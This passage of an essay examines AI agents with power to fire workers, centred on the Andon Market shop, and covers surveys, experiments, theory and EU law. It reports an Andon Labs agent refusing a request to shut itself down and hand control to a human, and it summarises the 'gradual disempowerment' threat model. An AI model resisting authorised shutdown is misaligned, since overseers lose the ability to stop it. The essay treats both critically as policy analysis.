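James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad applied the argument to software in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022). They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm largely or entirely determines. On ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, software hands out jobs, sets pay and closes accounts, and workers often can't see how. But Muldoon and Raekstad say that the company's owners and managers, not the software itself, dominate the workers through this system.

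Andon Labs could overrule Luna, change its instructions or switch it off, so the power over the employee belonged to the company. A rule that constrained only the AI would still let the owners dismiss the same person by other means. The AI's own tendencies become a separate problem when nobody checks its decisions, even if someone could.

### The defence of at-will contracts

The legal scholar Richard Epstein gave the classic answer to such complaints in *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984). He argued that letting either side end the job at will protects both. An employer can fire a worker who slacks, and a worker can quit if the employer demands too much, and neither has to prove anything in court. An employer that fires people on a whim loses workers it has trained, and the remaining staff may leave or ask for higher pay. Epstein thought these pressures prevented most abuse more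 cheaply than lawsuits over just cause could. He defended the at-will rule as a default, so workers and employers could still agree on something else.

The argument is strong where workers are scarce. A chef with three other offers can quit over an unreasonable manager, human or artificial, and an employer that loses several chefs will probably change its software. But a worker's threat to quit is often much weaker than an employer's threat to fire. Suppose a cashier earns $3,000 a month and would need three months to find another job. Being fired would cost her $9,000, but if she quit, the shop might be able to replace her within a week for $1,000.

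AI could widen that gap. News Anyway reports that Luna held about 20 job interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, or at most five hours in total. A human manager would have had to fit those hours around other duties, but an agent could as easily interview 200 people. Easier hiring weakens the pressure that Epstein relied on to restrain employers, because they can replace a lost worker more easily, though it also helps the unemployed by getting them more interviews.

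A defender of AI managers may fairly reply that human bosses already dominate at-will workers. But those bosses face limits that no law imposes. They don't see everything, while an agent can review every minute of camera footage. A company that wants to fire people unfairly also usually needs supervisors who will go along with it. In the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused many of the dishonest instructions that language models carried out. An AI manager could therefore turn a power that employers mostly held in theory into one they use every day.

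Software can also reduce domination. An employer could publish a list of grounds for dismissal and build a system that can't propose a dismissal on any other ground. An employer can't build that limit into a human manager, who may act on a mood. How much the list protects workers depends on who can change it. If the employer can add a ground overnight, the workers are no freer than before, although they can see the rules. At Andon Market the agent wrote the handbook, so even that modest restraint was missing.

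### Whether competition will spread the practice

Petersson expects strong competitive pressure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him telling a conference of chief operating officers that the danger to established companies would come from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". He estimated that AI could already run a vending machine business, and that it would be ready to run something like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in five.

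The prediction of companies with no humans doesn't fit the objection well, because those companies would have nobody to fire. If such companies take over a market, people will lose their jobs because their employers shrink or close, and a ban on AI dismissals wouldn't save those jobs. The relevant competition is between companies that still need workers, where one that replaces its managers with software may be able to charge less.

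So far, the commercial evidence is thin. News Anyway reports that Andon Market has made sales but is not yet profitable, with rent of $7,500 a month. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest launched in late 2026, AIs devise and run real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed there had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. New businesses usually lose money at first, so these may still succeed, but they don't yet threaten established companies.

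Even in simulation, AI models earn far less than a strong human might. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. Andon Labs' trend line shows the best score rising by roughly $822 a month, and at that pace models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. The pace may change, and the human figure is an estimate, not a measurement. But Petersson himself says that AI does better in simpler operations. A manager of 25 people has to cope with competing requests every week, and Lichtenberg describes an agent that lost track of orders when about 25 journalists sent it requests at once, then rushed to order everything the night before the event.

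AI managers could spread even if they aren't profitable, though. Gilman describes bosses who turn to AI for major personnel decisions on their own initiative. A manager who wants to avoid an awkward judgement may follow a chatbot's advice without any pressure from competitors. Even Barmann, who considers the shop a stunt, thinks it could be a sign of what is coming at ordinary businesses. The third premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that competition will make AI firing power hard to refuse.

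### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops a much broader version of the worry. It argues that people could lose control over their future without any AI seizing power or breaking a rule. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote, buy and protest, and partly because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and armies need soldiers, so none of them can ignore human interests completely.

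As AI takes over more of this work, the institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. An organisation that keeps humans in charge for the sake of it may lose to one that doesn't. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another. Companies that earn money without employing many people can spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that taxes those companies relies less on taxing its citizens' incomes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose so much influence that they could no longer reverse the process.

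Firing power is especially important under this argument because supervisors are among the people a company depends on. If 50 store managers refuse to dismiss anyone for joining a union, head office has a serious problem, which it wouldn't have if one AI system ran all 50 stores. Replacing the managers would remove that human check on the company, but the cashiers would still have some power, since an AI agent can't stock shelves or unlock a door by hand and a strike would close the shops. They would keep that power at least until robots could do their jobs too.

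Critics reply that the story leaves out how people would respond, since they would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them to warn of a dangerous trend and help stop it. On this view, a permanent loss of control would require either AI that disobeys or a small group of people who use it to take power from everyone else, and both are more familiar dangers. Critics can also point out that earlier machines replaced much human labour without leaving most people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people still had to do the thinking for those machines, and that an owner who wants to stop may be unable to do so without losing out to rivals who carry on.

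The critics' reply is less reassuring for a cashier, because she probably owns little or none of the company. An AI that faithfully serves the owners may still leave her without influence, and her protection would then have to come from her vote, her union or the difficulty of replacing her. But the theory describes a future economy, and no existing data can confirm it. It is a reason to watch how many human decision-makers a company has removed, but there is very little basis for saying how likely the outcome is.

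### When many employers use the same model

Epstein's defence assumes that a worker who leaves one boss can find a different one. That may stop being true if many employers use the same AI.

Suppose a good cashier loses her job and applies to five supermarkets, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly judging her unreliable. If the five judge independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If they all rely on one shared judgement, a single mistake shuts her out of all five, and the chance of that is one in ten.

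The shared model makes no more mistakes than the independent employers do. The figures for 100,000 such workers show where the difference lies.

| | Five independent judgements | One shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Workers wrongly rejected at least once | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

When all five supermarkets share one judgement, far fewer people are rejected by any of them, but a worker who is rejected by all five may have to leave the trade instead of finding work at another. Similarly, a dismissed worker may lose her next job too if her new employer's AI assesses her record the way the last one did.

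Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer may wrong nobody, but that an arbitrary algorithm which many employers use can shut the same people out of a whole range of opportunities. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that employers can also suffer, because they can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

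Real employers fall between the two extremes. Human managers aren't independent, because they read the same references and often share the same prejudices. Two firms with the same model may give it different handbooks and records, so its mistakes would differ. But partial overlap is enough to cause harm. If the five supermarkets share one judgement for half of all applicants and judge the other half independently, about one good worker in 20 still gets five rejections.

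Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem either, because different models can share a bias, as the preference for women's names in Rozado's hiring experiment suggests. The replay of the Andon Market dismissal is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, since the models may have agreed only because the case was clear. A regulator could measure how much the mistakes overlap by giving several models the same files with known right answers and counting how often they get the same file wrong.

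An advantage of a shared model is that whoever discovers a mistake in it can correct it for every employer at once, while nobody can correct 500 prejudiced managers that quickly. This only helps if the people the model has misjudged can find out and have somewhere to complain. The arithmetic in this argument is certain, but it is unclear how many employers will rely on the same judgement.

### Whether people could take the power back

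At present, people can easily take this power back. The shop's workers have guaranteed pay and legal protection. Andon Labs promised in its launch announcement that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, though Lichtenberg notes that the company added "For now."

Lichtenberg also reports that an Andon Labs agent refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because a shop's manager shouldn't step down just because a customer asks, and the same agent had also rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval. An employer should check whether the agent obeys a shutdown order from someone entitled to give one.

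The organisation around the software is likely to be the harder obstacle. Suppose a chain replaces the managers of its 500 shops, each paid $60,000 a year, with AI. It saves $30 million a year before paying for the software. After three years, the former managers have found other work, nobody has trained successors, and prices may already reflect the saving. Head office can still switch off the AI in a minute, but it would then have 500 shops with no one able to judge a dismissal. The chain could avoid this by keeping some experienced managers and having them decide real cases, though it would give up part of the saving.

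Governments can reverse a practice too. California restricted warehouse quotas years after employers had begun to automate them, and the Dutch authority fined Uber for conduct that had started eight years earlier. These cases suggest that the law can recover some control, though slowly and after many workers have lost income. They weaken the strongest version of the fourth premise, that the loss is permanent, but support a weaker version, that refusing a power at the start is easier than recovering it later.

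### Limited and unlimited firing power

Only the second of the four premises is currently well supported. The evidence for the first comes from simulated trading, and the third and fourth are forecasts. Petersson's warning therefore doesn't show that a bad future is likely, but it does identify conditions that would make one more likely. Employers and legislators can act on some of those conditions now.

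The argument about domination applies to any power to fire workers at will that isn't accountable to them, whether a human or an AI holds it. Someone who accepts the argument but would still let human managers fire people without a reason needs to explain why only software should be restrained. Part of the explanation is that software removes practical limits on a human boss, such as inattention and reluctant supervisors. That justifies stricter rules for AI managers, but it isn't a reason to leave at-will dismissal by humans unchanged.

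The argument doesn't count against every form of AI firing power, because Pettit objected to power that its holder can use arbitrarily. If an AI can act only on a few published grounds, and workers can contest the result before someone who can reverse it, much of the arbitrariness is gone. Such bounded authority (power over employment limited in advance by kind of decision, grounds, number or duration) might even leave a worker freer than an unrestrained human boss would.

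But limits that the employer can lift whenever it likes offer little protection against domination, and the employer would drop them first if competition became as fierce as Petersson expects. A promise that holds "for now" is the kind of favour Pettit's slave receives from a kind master. The limits answer the objection only if they are in a law or a collective agreement that the employer can't change alone. A legislator who doubts that any such limit would last has a reasonable case for refusing AI managers firing power altogether, since the harm of waiting is a few years of higher management costs. That case rests on caution about risks nobody can yet measure, so the legislator should be willing to reconsider it once there is better evidence.

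## Finding out what workers and the public accept

The moral arguments leave room for disagreement, so a legislator or an employer may want to ask the people who would work under an AI manager whether they would accept one. Most of them have never had an AI manager, so their answers to a pollster are predictions, and they may react differently once one has disciplined or dismissed someone. A worker who stays in such a job may just need the money, so staying is weak evidence that she agreed to the arrangement.

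### Surveys that mention firing

Few pollsters have asked about firing itself. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults from December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Pew asked whether they favoured or opposed employers using information that AI had collected and analysed about how people do their jobs to decide whether someone "is fired". Of the respondents, 55% opposed this, 14% favoured it and 29% were not sure. But 62% had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to collect such information, so the answers are best read as first impressions from almost four years ago.

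The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports a survey of 26,415 people across all 27 EU countries, conducted between 25 April and 22 May 2024. Interviewers asked how positively or negatively people saw eight uses of digital technologies, including AI, at work. For "automatically firing workers", 78% gave a negative answer, including 54% who chose the most negative one, and 16% gave a positive answer. Monitoring workers was the next least popular use, at 63% negative. Men were more positive than women about most of the uses, but the results for automatic firing were the same for both.

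A newer American poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about AI bosses without mentioning dismissal. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked whether they would take a job in which they reported directly to an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their working hours. Of those surveyed, 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing.

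The table puts these answers beside others from the same surveys. The last column leaves out people who had no opinion.

| Use of AI | Survey | For | Against | Against, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating tasks or shifts | EU, 2024 | 49% | 44% | 47% |
| Reviewing job applications | US, 2022 | 28% | 41% | 59% |
| Assessing performance | EU, 2024 | 36% | 57% | 61% |
| Informing a decision to promote | US, 2022 | 22% | 47% | 68% |
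| Informing a decision to fire | US, 2022 | 14% | 55% | 80% |
| Firing automatically | EU, 2024 | 16% | 78% | 83% |
| Acting as direct supervisor | US, 2026 | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| Making the final hiring decision | US, 2022 | 7% | 71% | 91% |

Among people with an opinion, Europeans were three points more likely than Americans to oppose AI in dismissals. The gap among all respondents was much wider, at 78% to 55%, mostly because more Americans were undecided. Those who were unsure in 2022 may since have reached different views from people who already had an opinion.

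Wording probably explains another contrast between polls. About half of Europeans liked the idea of software that allocates tasks or shifts, while four in five Americans told Quinnipiac they would refuse a job where an AI supervisor did much the same. The polls differ in country and year, and only Quinnipiac asked people about their own job. But "supervisor" also suggests someone who can punish, and respondents may have had that in mind. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether they did, so its 80% figure measures opposition to AI bosses, not to AI firing.

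Summaries of polls need the same care. *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission's press release for the EU survey, reports that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. But the closest question in the survey seems to be whether such technology "can be used to make accurate decisions", and 53% agreed. Someone can believe that a machine is accurate and still not want it to decide whether she keeps her job.

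### Advice from an AI and decisions by an AI

People object much less to an AI that advises than to one that decides. In the Pew survey, 41% opposed using AI to review job applications, while 71% opposed using it to make the final hiring decision. Quinnipiac's pollsters found a similar preference in medicine. Even if an AI tool were proven to read scans more accurately than a human, 81% of people would want to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and only 3% on the AI alone.

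Neither result clearly applies to dismissal. Reviewing applications is both an early stage of hiring and a smaller role for the AI, so the Pew comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Also, 80% of Americans with an opinion objected even to firing decisions that AI only informed. Employers therefore can't assume that people would accept AI dismissals if a manager signed off on them.

A pollster could find out fairly cheaply how an AI's role affects people's acceptance of a firing by giving three random groups of 1,000 people the same story about a cashier dismissed for lateness. In one version a manager decides, in another a manager decides on an AI's recommendation, and in the third the AI decides. Groups of that size would reliably reveal differences of about six percentage points. The story should also mention how long the manager spent on the case, because people who accept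 a manager's decision presumably picture someone who reads the file, and their approval doesn't extend to a manager who has only eight minutes and an AI's score to go on.

### Experiments on fairness

Experiments can add to surveys by showing what people object to. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people recruited online to read about a managerial decision, described as made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants found the two about equally fair when the decision was to assign or schedule work. But when it was to hire someone or evaluate their work, they found the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about the outcome. They seemed to accept software for mechanical tasks and to want a person where they thought the task needed human judgement. The study did not test dismissal, but judging whether someone deserves to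 be fired is much closer to evaluating their work than to scheduling it.

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total, followed by a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People considered the same decision less fair when an algorithm had made it, because they thought the algorithm reduced them to numbers. They assumed it had ignored their circumstances and qualities that are hard to count, and so had relied on less accurate information than a human would.

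An employer can check whether that assumption is true of its own system. It is true of a program that counts the shop assistant's three late arrivals but doesn't process her text message, though it may be false of a language-model agent that reads the message and asks about the school. Lee and Newman's team ran their experiments before such agents existed, so their results may overstate how unfair people would find an AI that takes a worker's explanation into account. Researchers should repeat the experiments with one.

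The outcome also affects people's reactions. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Sarah Bankins and colleagues varied the decision-maker and the result across six areas of personnel management. Participants generally felt that a human treated them with more respect than an AI did. On some measures, though, they preferred good news from an AI to bad news from a person. An employer will therefore learn little about how staff would react to being dismissed by an AI from testing their opinion of one that grants leave requests.

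Most of these studies asked people to imagine a decision. In Brice Corgnet's *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (2023), either a human boss or an algorithm actually dismissed one of two workers in a laboratory experiment. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the boss was free to choose. Dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the human's decision than to the algorithm's, judging by their later performance and questionnaire answers.

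This is the best experimental evidence in favour of AI firing power, because the participants experienced dismissal. But the algorithm followed a fixed rule and the human boss didn't, so workers may have preferred the rule to the boss's discretion, whoever applied it. A fairer comparison would include a human boss bound by the same rule. The workers also lost only a place in an experiment, which is much less serious than losing the income that pays their rent.

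Still, the result fits with an earlier one about people's own jobs. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019) that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot hurt their self-esteem less, although they worried more about their economic future. The study was about who takes over the work, not who decides on the dismissal. But it is a reason to doubt that the EU survey's findings on "workers" in general predict how people would feel about their own dismissal.

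### What the workers at Andon Market said

The shop at the centre of the debate is one of the few places where reporters have interviewed people who work for an AI manager. Many outlets have repeated the workers' quotations, so it helps to trace each one to its original source.

The harshest comment comes from Felix Carson, who still worked at the shop after the dismissal and spoke to Perrigo for TIME. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that he called Luna a lenient manager but said of working for an AI, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." He hoped AI managers would not become common. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) also quotes him as saying of the AI industry that "just because you can doesn't mean you should", and reports that he too thought a human manager would have dismissed his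 colleague sooner.

The most relaxed account appeared three days later in Pirate Wires (2026), an American news outlet. An unnamed part-time employee said the work was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was failing to make money.

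Ynet reports that employees described working for Luna as "nauseating" and "disgusting". The accounts of TIME's interview attribute "nauseating" to one worker and don't attribute "disgusting" to any. Ynet is an Israeli outlet, so "disgusting" might come from translation, and it shouldn't count as another worker's opinion until someone finds its source.

Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* relays a milder statement from before the dismissal, which a new employee, Felix Johnson, gave to NBC News. He had worried that the job advertisement was an AI scam, but after Luna interviewed him, he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised". He may be the same person as Carson, since they share a first name and the staff is tiny, but the surnames differ and nobody has explained why. If he is, his favourable first impression turned to disgust after a few months under an AI manager.

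With so few employees, the anonymous worker could even be Carson. The two accounts are compatible, because a job can be both easy and nauseating. A worker can enjoy the shifts under an undemanding boss and still feel degraded by answering to a machine, or anxious about what it may do next. A staff survey that covered only job satisfaction would miss those feelings.

The dismissed employee, whose opinion would be most useful, did not respond to requests for comment. Everyone quoted had kept their job and was speaking about an employer that could still dismiss them. Anonymity gives them some protection, but in a shop this small the employer can probably guess who spoke.

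### Whether taking the job counts as consent

Carson's "I'm here because I need work" raises the problem of consent. He took the job and stayed, and nobody forced him. A defender of AI managers can argue that he must have preferred it to his alternatives, and that a ban would have removed his best option. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a strong form of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a worker with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if the other people whose choices limited those options acted within their rights.

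Someone can accept this without concluding that the terms of the job are fair. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be voluntary, leave both sides better off and still take unfair advantage of one of them. Someone stranded in the desert would willingly pay $1,000 for a lift into town. We can infer from her agreement that she needed the lift, but not whether the price was reasonable.

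Workers' consent to AI firing power is also weaker than their consent to most contract terms, because they often can't know what they are agreeing to. Staff hired before Luna tightened the shop's phone rules had agreed to work for an AI manager, but they couldn't have agreed to a rule that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a new model may judge workers more or less strictly even though their contracts haven't changed.

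European data protection authorities generally presume that workers can't freely consent to their employer's use of their data, since they may fear what will happen if they refuse. Adding a consent clause to the employment contract will therefore rarely be enough for an employer to use the explicit-consent exception to the EU's ban on solely automated decisions.

In Quinnipiac's survey, 20% of people with household incomes below $50,000 were willing to work for an AI supervisor, compared with 11% to 13% in higher income groups. Poorer workers may feel more economic pressure to take such a job, but they may also have had worse human bosses. The groups are small, so the true gap could be a few points narrower or wider.

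An employer can learn more by letting workers refuse without penalty. Suppose a chain lets 100 new employees choose whether a manager or an AI will decide on any dismissal, at the same pay and without telling their supervisor what they chose. If 85 choose the manager, the chain can't treat the fact that all 100 took the job as evidence that they accepted the AI. If it then offers an extra dollar an hour to anyone who switches, and 50 of the 85 do, it learns that a dollar an hour is enough to change their choice. Those 50 may still object to the AI, and the people who most need the money will be the first to switch.

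A union can negotiate on behalf of workers who couldn't safely refuse alone. In the EU survey, 77% of respondents thought it important to involve workers and their representatives in designing and adopting new technology. A secret ballot would be better evidence of consent than a signature on a contract, as long as members know the grounds for dismissal and can vote again when these change. However, a majority could still accept an AI whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority.

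### From dislike to a wrong

Some of the 78% who opposed automatic firing may dislike dismissal in any form. The interviewers didn't ask how people felt about managers firing workers, and few respondents would have been enthusiastic about that either. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the opposition is to a machine making the decision, so the figure doesn't prove that automatic firing is wrong.

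People can also object to a practice because they are mistaken about it. If a worker thinks an AI ignored her explanation when it actually read and weighed it, her sense of unfairness is real but rests on an error, which the employer could correct by showing her the record. If the AI did ignore her explanation, she is making the objection about reasons and respect in everyday language. Pollsters and employers should therefore ask people why they object, then check whether the reason holds for the system they are objecting to.

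Public opinion matters even when it doesn't prove a moral point. Distress is a harm, and an employer that makes its staff feel sick owes them a reason. Legislators in a democracy may also act on what voters want, within the limits of other people's rights. In the EU survey, 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work, and 19% did not. That is a decent mandate for a rule against solely automated dismissal, but a weaker one for banning AI recommendations, which the survey did not cover.

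### Whether people will get used to it

Defenders of AI managers often expect the dislike to fade, as it has with other new technologies, and some evidence supports them. In the EU survey, respondents who knew how their employer used digital technology were more positive about all eight uses than those who didn't. For allocating tasks or shifts, 63% of those who knew were positive, compared with 36% of those who didn't. However, employers that are open about their software may also use it more considerately, so familiarity might not be the cause.

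Comparisons between countries, however, show that people can be comfortable with AI at work and still reject its use for firing. In Denmark, 86% of people had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, the highest share the Commission reported, but only 2% had a positive view of automatic firing. In Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands, more than 70% of workers knew how their employer used such technology, and at least 93% of people disliked automatic firing. Support for automatic firing was highest in Poland, at 33%.

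Americans have become more pessimistic about AI as more of them have used it. According to Quinnipiac University, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The youngest adults said they knew the most about AI, but 82% of them were unwilling to work for an AI supervisor, about the same share as among other adults.

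Using AI as a tool doesn't lead workers to accept being supervised by it, perhaps because the two experiences are different. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) describes workers' experiences with AI as largely positive but notes that technology used to monitor and manage workers can increase their stress. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to follow the same workers for a year or two under an AI manager that can dismiss them, and include those who left or lost their jobs. If they surveyed only the people who remained, opinion would appear to improve as the unhappiest workers left.

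Even if the dislike faded, it might be because people had given up. The economist Amartya Sen has warned that people in bad circumstances adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they are doing. A cashier who has only ever had AI managers may stop expecting anyone to hear her excuse. To tell resignation from approval, a researcher could offer to have a human decide her case, without any disadvantage to her, and see whether she accepts.

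### When people are not angry enough

Although the public is hostile to AI bosses, people may not object strongly when one treats somebody unjustly. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies in which participants read about companies where either a person or an algorithm had discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when it was the algorithm, mainly because they didn't think it was motivated by prejudice. They included technology workers and members of the public, so the reaction isn't limited to people who know little about software.

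People reasonably blame a manager who despises women more than a program that has no malice. But participants also held the company less responsible when an algorithm discriminated, and were less likely to find it legally liable. The rejected women had lost just as much, and the algorithm's lack of malice doesn't excuse a company that could have tested it for bias beforehand but didn't.

These scenarios concerned hiring, and the same might not hold for dismissal, where an identifiable person has lost something she had. Corgnet's laboratory results suggest it could hold, since the dismissed workers themselves reacted less strongly when the decision came from an algorithm. An employer might welcome this as a kinder way to let people go, but it might equally learn that it can dismiss more people with less trouble.

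Anger at unfair dismissals is useful in a labour market because it often leads workers to call their union, colleagues to resign, customers to stay away or journalists to investigate. Epstein's defence of at-will employment depends on some of these reactions. If people don't get angry when an AI dismisses someone unfairly, the employer has less reason to be careful.

When workers are less outraged, even a well-meaning employer can also miss its mistakes. Suppose a chain wrongly dismisses 50 workers a year under human managers, and 20 of them complain. It then installs an AI manager that wrongly dismisses 80 a year, but only 16 complain because the rest assume a computer has nothing against them. Complaints have fallen by 20% while wrongful dismissals have risen by 60%. An employer, union or regulator can detect this by having someone independent re-examine a random sample of all dismissals,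 contested or not.

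## Setting the limits of an AI manager's authority

If workers are slow to complain about an AI manager, complaints won't restrain it much, so an employer or a legislator has to set limits before the system starts work. They can choose from at least six levels of authority, not just between letting an AI fire people and forbidding it. The levels differ in which errors they prevent, how much they cost and how easily an employer can evade them.

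### Six levels of authority

At the strictest level, the AI has no part in dismissals, and managers may not use its logs, scores or advice when considering one. This keeps out the AI's mistakes, but it also keeps out evidence that could save a worker's job, such as the shop assistant's text message about the school, and leaves the decision to managers with biases of their own. A manager can evade the ban by asking a chatbot on her own phone, or by looking at a dashboard and then writing up a different reason. An employer that is serious about the ban has to keep the scores off managers' screens.

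An AI at the next level records facts but draws no conclusions from them. It can log that the assistant clocked in at 9.12 and attach her message, but it can't label the lateness "unexcused", since that is a judgement. A manager has to spend time reading the file and thinking about it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the selection of facts can be unfair. A log that covers one cashier's phone use but not her colleagues' can make her look worse than them, even if it contains no criticism. The employer should therefore have the system record the same things about everyone, including their explanations.

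An AI with the authority to recommend dismissals can also investigate and present the case to a manager, who accepts or refuses it. How many bad dismissals this prevents depends on how carefully the manager reviews each case, and a careless manager will refuse very few. An employer can evade the limit by approving every recommendation, and the records will look the same as if a manager had really reviewed them.

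The AI might instead be allowed to suspend a worker on full pay until a person decides whether to fire them. This suits emergencies, for example when cash is disappearing from a till at night and no manager is awake. For a cashier who earns $3,000 a month, the employer pays roughly $140 for each working day of the suspension, which gives it a reason to decide quickly. An employer can abuse the arrangement by paying only basic hours to someone who relies on tips and extra shifts, or by prolonging the suspension until the worker finds another job. Couriers paid by the delivery have no fixed wage, so "full pay" would have to mean their average earnings over, say, the previous 12 weeks. The suspension should lapse after a fixed number of days, so that the worker returns if nobody has decided.

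At the fifth level, the AI dismisses people itself, but only on a few listed grounds. A delivery firm might let it dismiss a driver only if the licensing authority reports that his licence has been revoked. A short list prevents arbitrary dismissals and lets workers know in advance what they could be dismissed for. But whoever writes the list can't foresee every case, such as a report about another driver with the same name. Lists also tend to grow, and one vague entry like "conduct harmful to the business" removes the limit. If lateness is on the list and the same AI draws up the roster, it can create the ground for dismissal by giving early Sunday shifts to someone whose first bus arrives at half past nine.

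The loosest level lets the AI dismiss anyone for any reason the employer could lawfully use. This saves managers time and might stop a shift supervisor from firing someone over a grudge. But the employer is still liable for decisions whose reasons nobody examined, and workers have no protection beyond what the law already gives them.

### Cutting a worker's shifts to nothing

An AI that cannot fire anyone can still cause a worker to quit if it controls the schedule. A cashier who works 32 hours a week at $18 an hour earns $576. If the AI cuts her to one four-hour shift a week, she earns $72 and will probably resign within a month. The employer can then truthfully say that it dismissed nobody. American courts sometimes treat such a resignation as a dismissal, called constructive discharge, but the worker usually has to show that conditions were so bad that a reasonable person would have left.

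Luna's own handbook listed reduced hours as a possible penalty for repeated lateness, so cutting hours is an ordinary sanction. An AI can also cut a worker's hours without intending to. A scheduling system that gives the most shifts to the fastest workers will gradually leave the slowest one with very few. Other decisions can have the same result, such as letting a temporary contract run out or sending a driver only the worst-paid jobs.

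Any limit on an AI manager's power to fire people therefore needs an accompanying rule about hours and pay. Current laws that limit AI dismissals differ a good deal in how they treat hours and pay.

### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the strictest of these laws in 2024. Its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that use an app or website to organise work requested by customers, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms, if they use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, "or any other decision of equivalent detriment".

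That last phrase matters most for the shift-cutting problem. A platform that keeps a courier's account open but stops offering her work has arguably done her equivalent harm, so a person would have to make that decision. The article also bars software from suspending workers on its own, as the suspension level described above would allow, even if they keep their pay. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. It protects everyone who works through a platform, whether they are legally employees or self-employed.

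The directive limits even the recording level. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, to predict whether they will join a union, or to collect data about them when they aren't working or offering to work.

Article 10 also requires that the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives. If it finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the system or abandoning it.

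The requirements for training and authority, however, apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the system. Article 10(5) doesn't repeat them for the person who decides to close an account, or define what taking a decision involves. A platform could try to comply by having a clerk click "approve". A court would probably expect more, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in the Uber case, but the text leaves that to the court.

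A company that breaks the data protection rules on algorithmic management can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the same maximum as for the most serious GDPR offences.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until her state does so, a courier has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law, because a directive binds governments and she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. In 2021, Spain began to presume that delivery riders are employees and gave works councils a right to information about algorithms that affect people's jobs. Neither measure requires a person to decide on a deactivation, so Spain too needs a rule equivalent to Article 10(5).

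The directive doesn't cover the shop assistant, because a shop with its own staff isn't a digital labour platform, however much of its management it hands to software.

### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to employers of every kind. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems meant to decide whether to promote someone or end their employment, to assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers.

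The high-risk label attaches conditions to the six levels but doesn't prohibit any of them. The supplier has to manage risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The employer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Under this law, an employer could meet all these conditions and still let the AI make the first decision on a dismissal.

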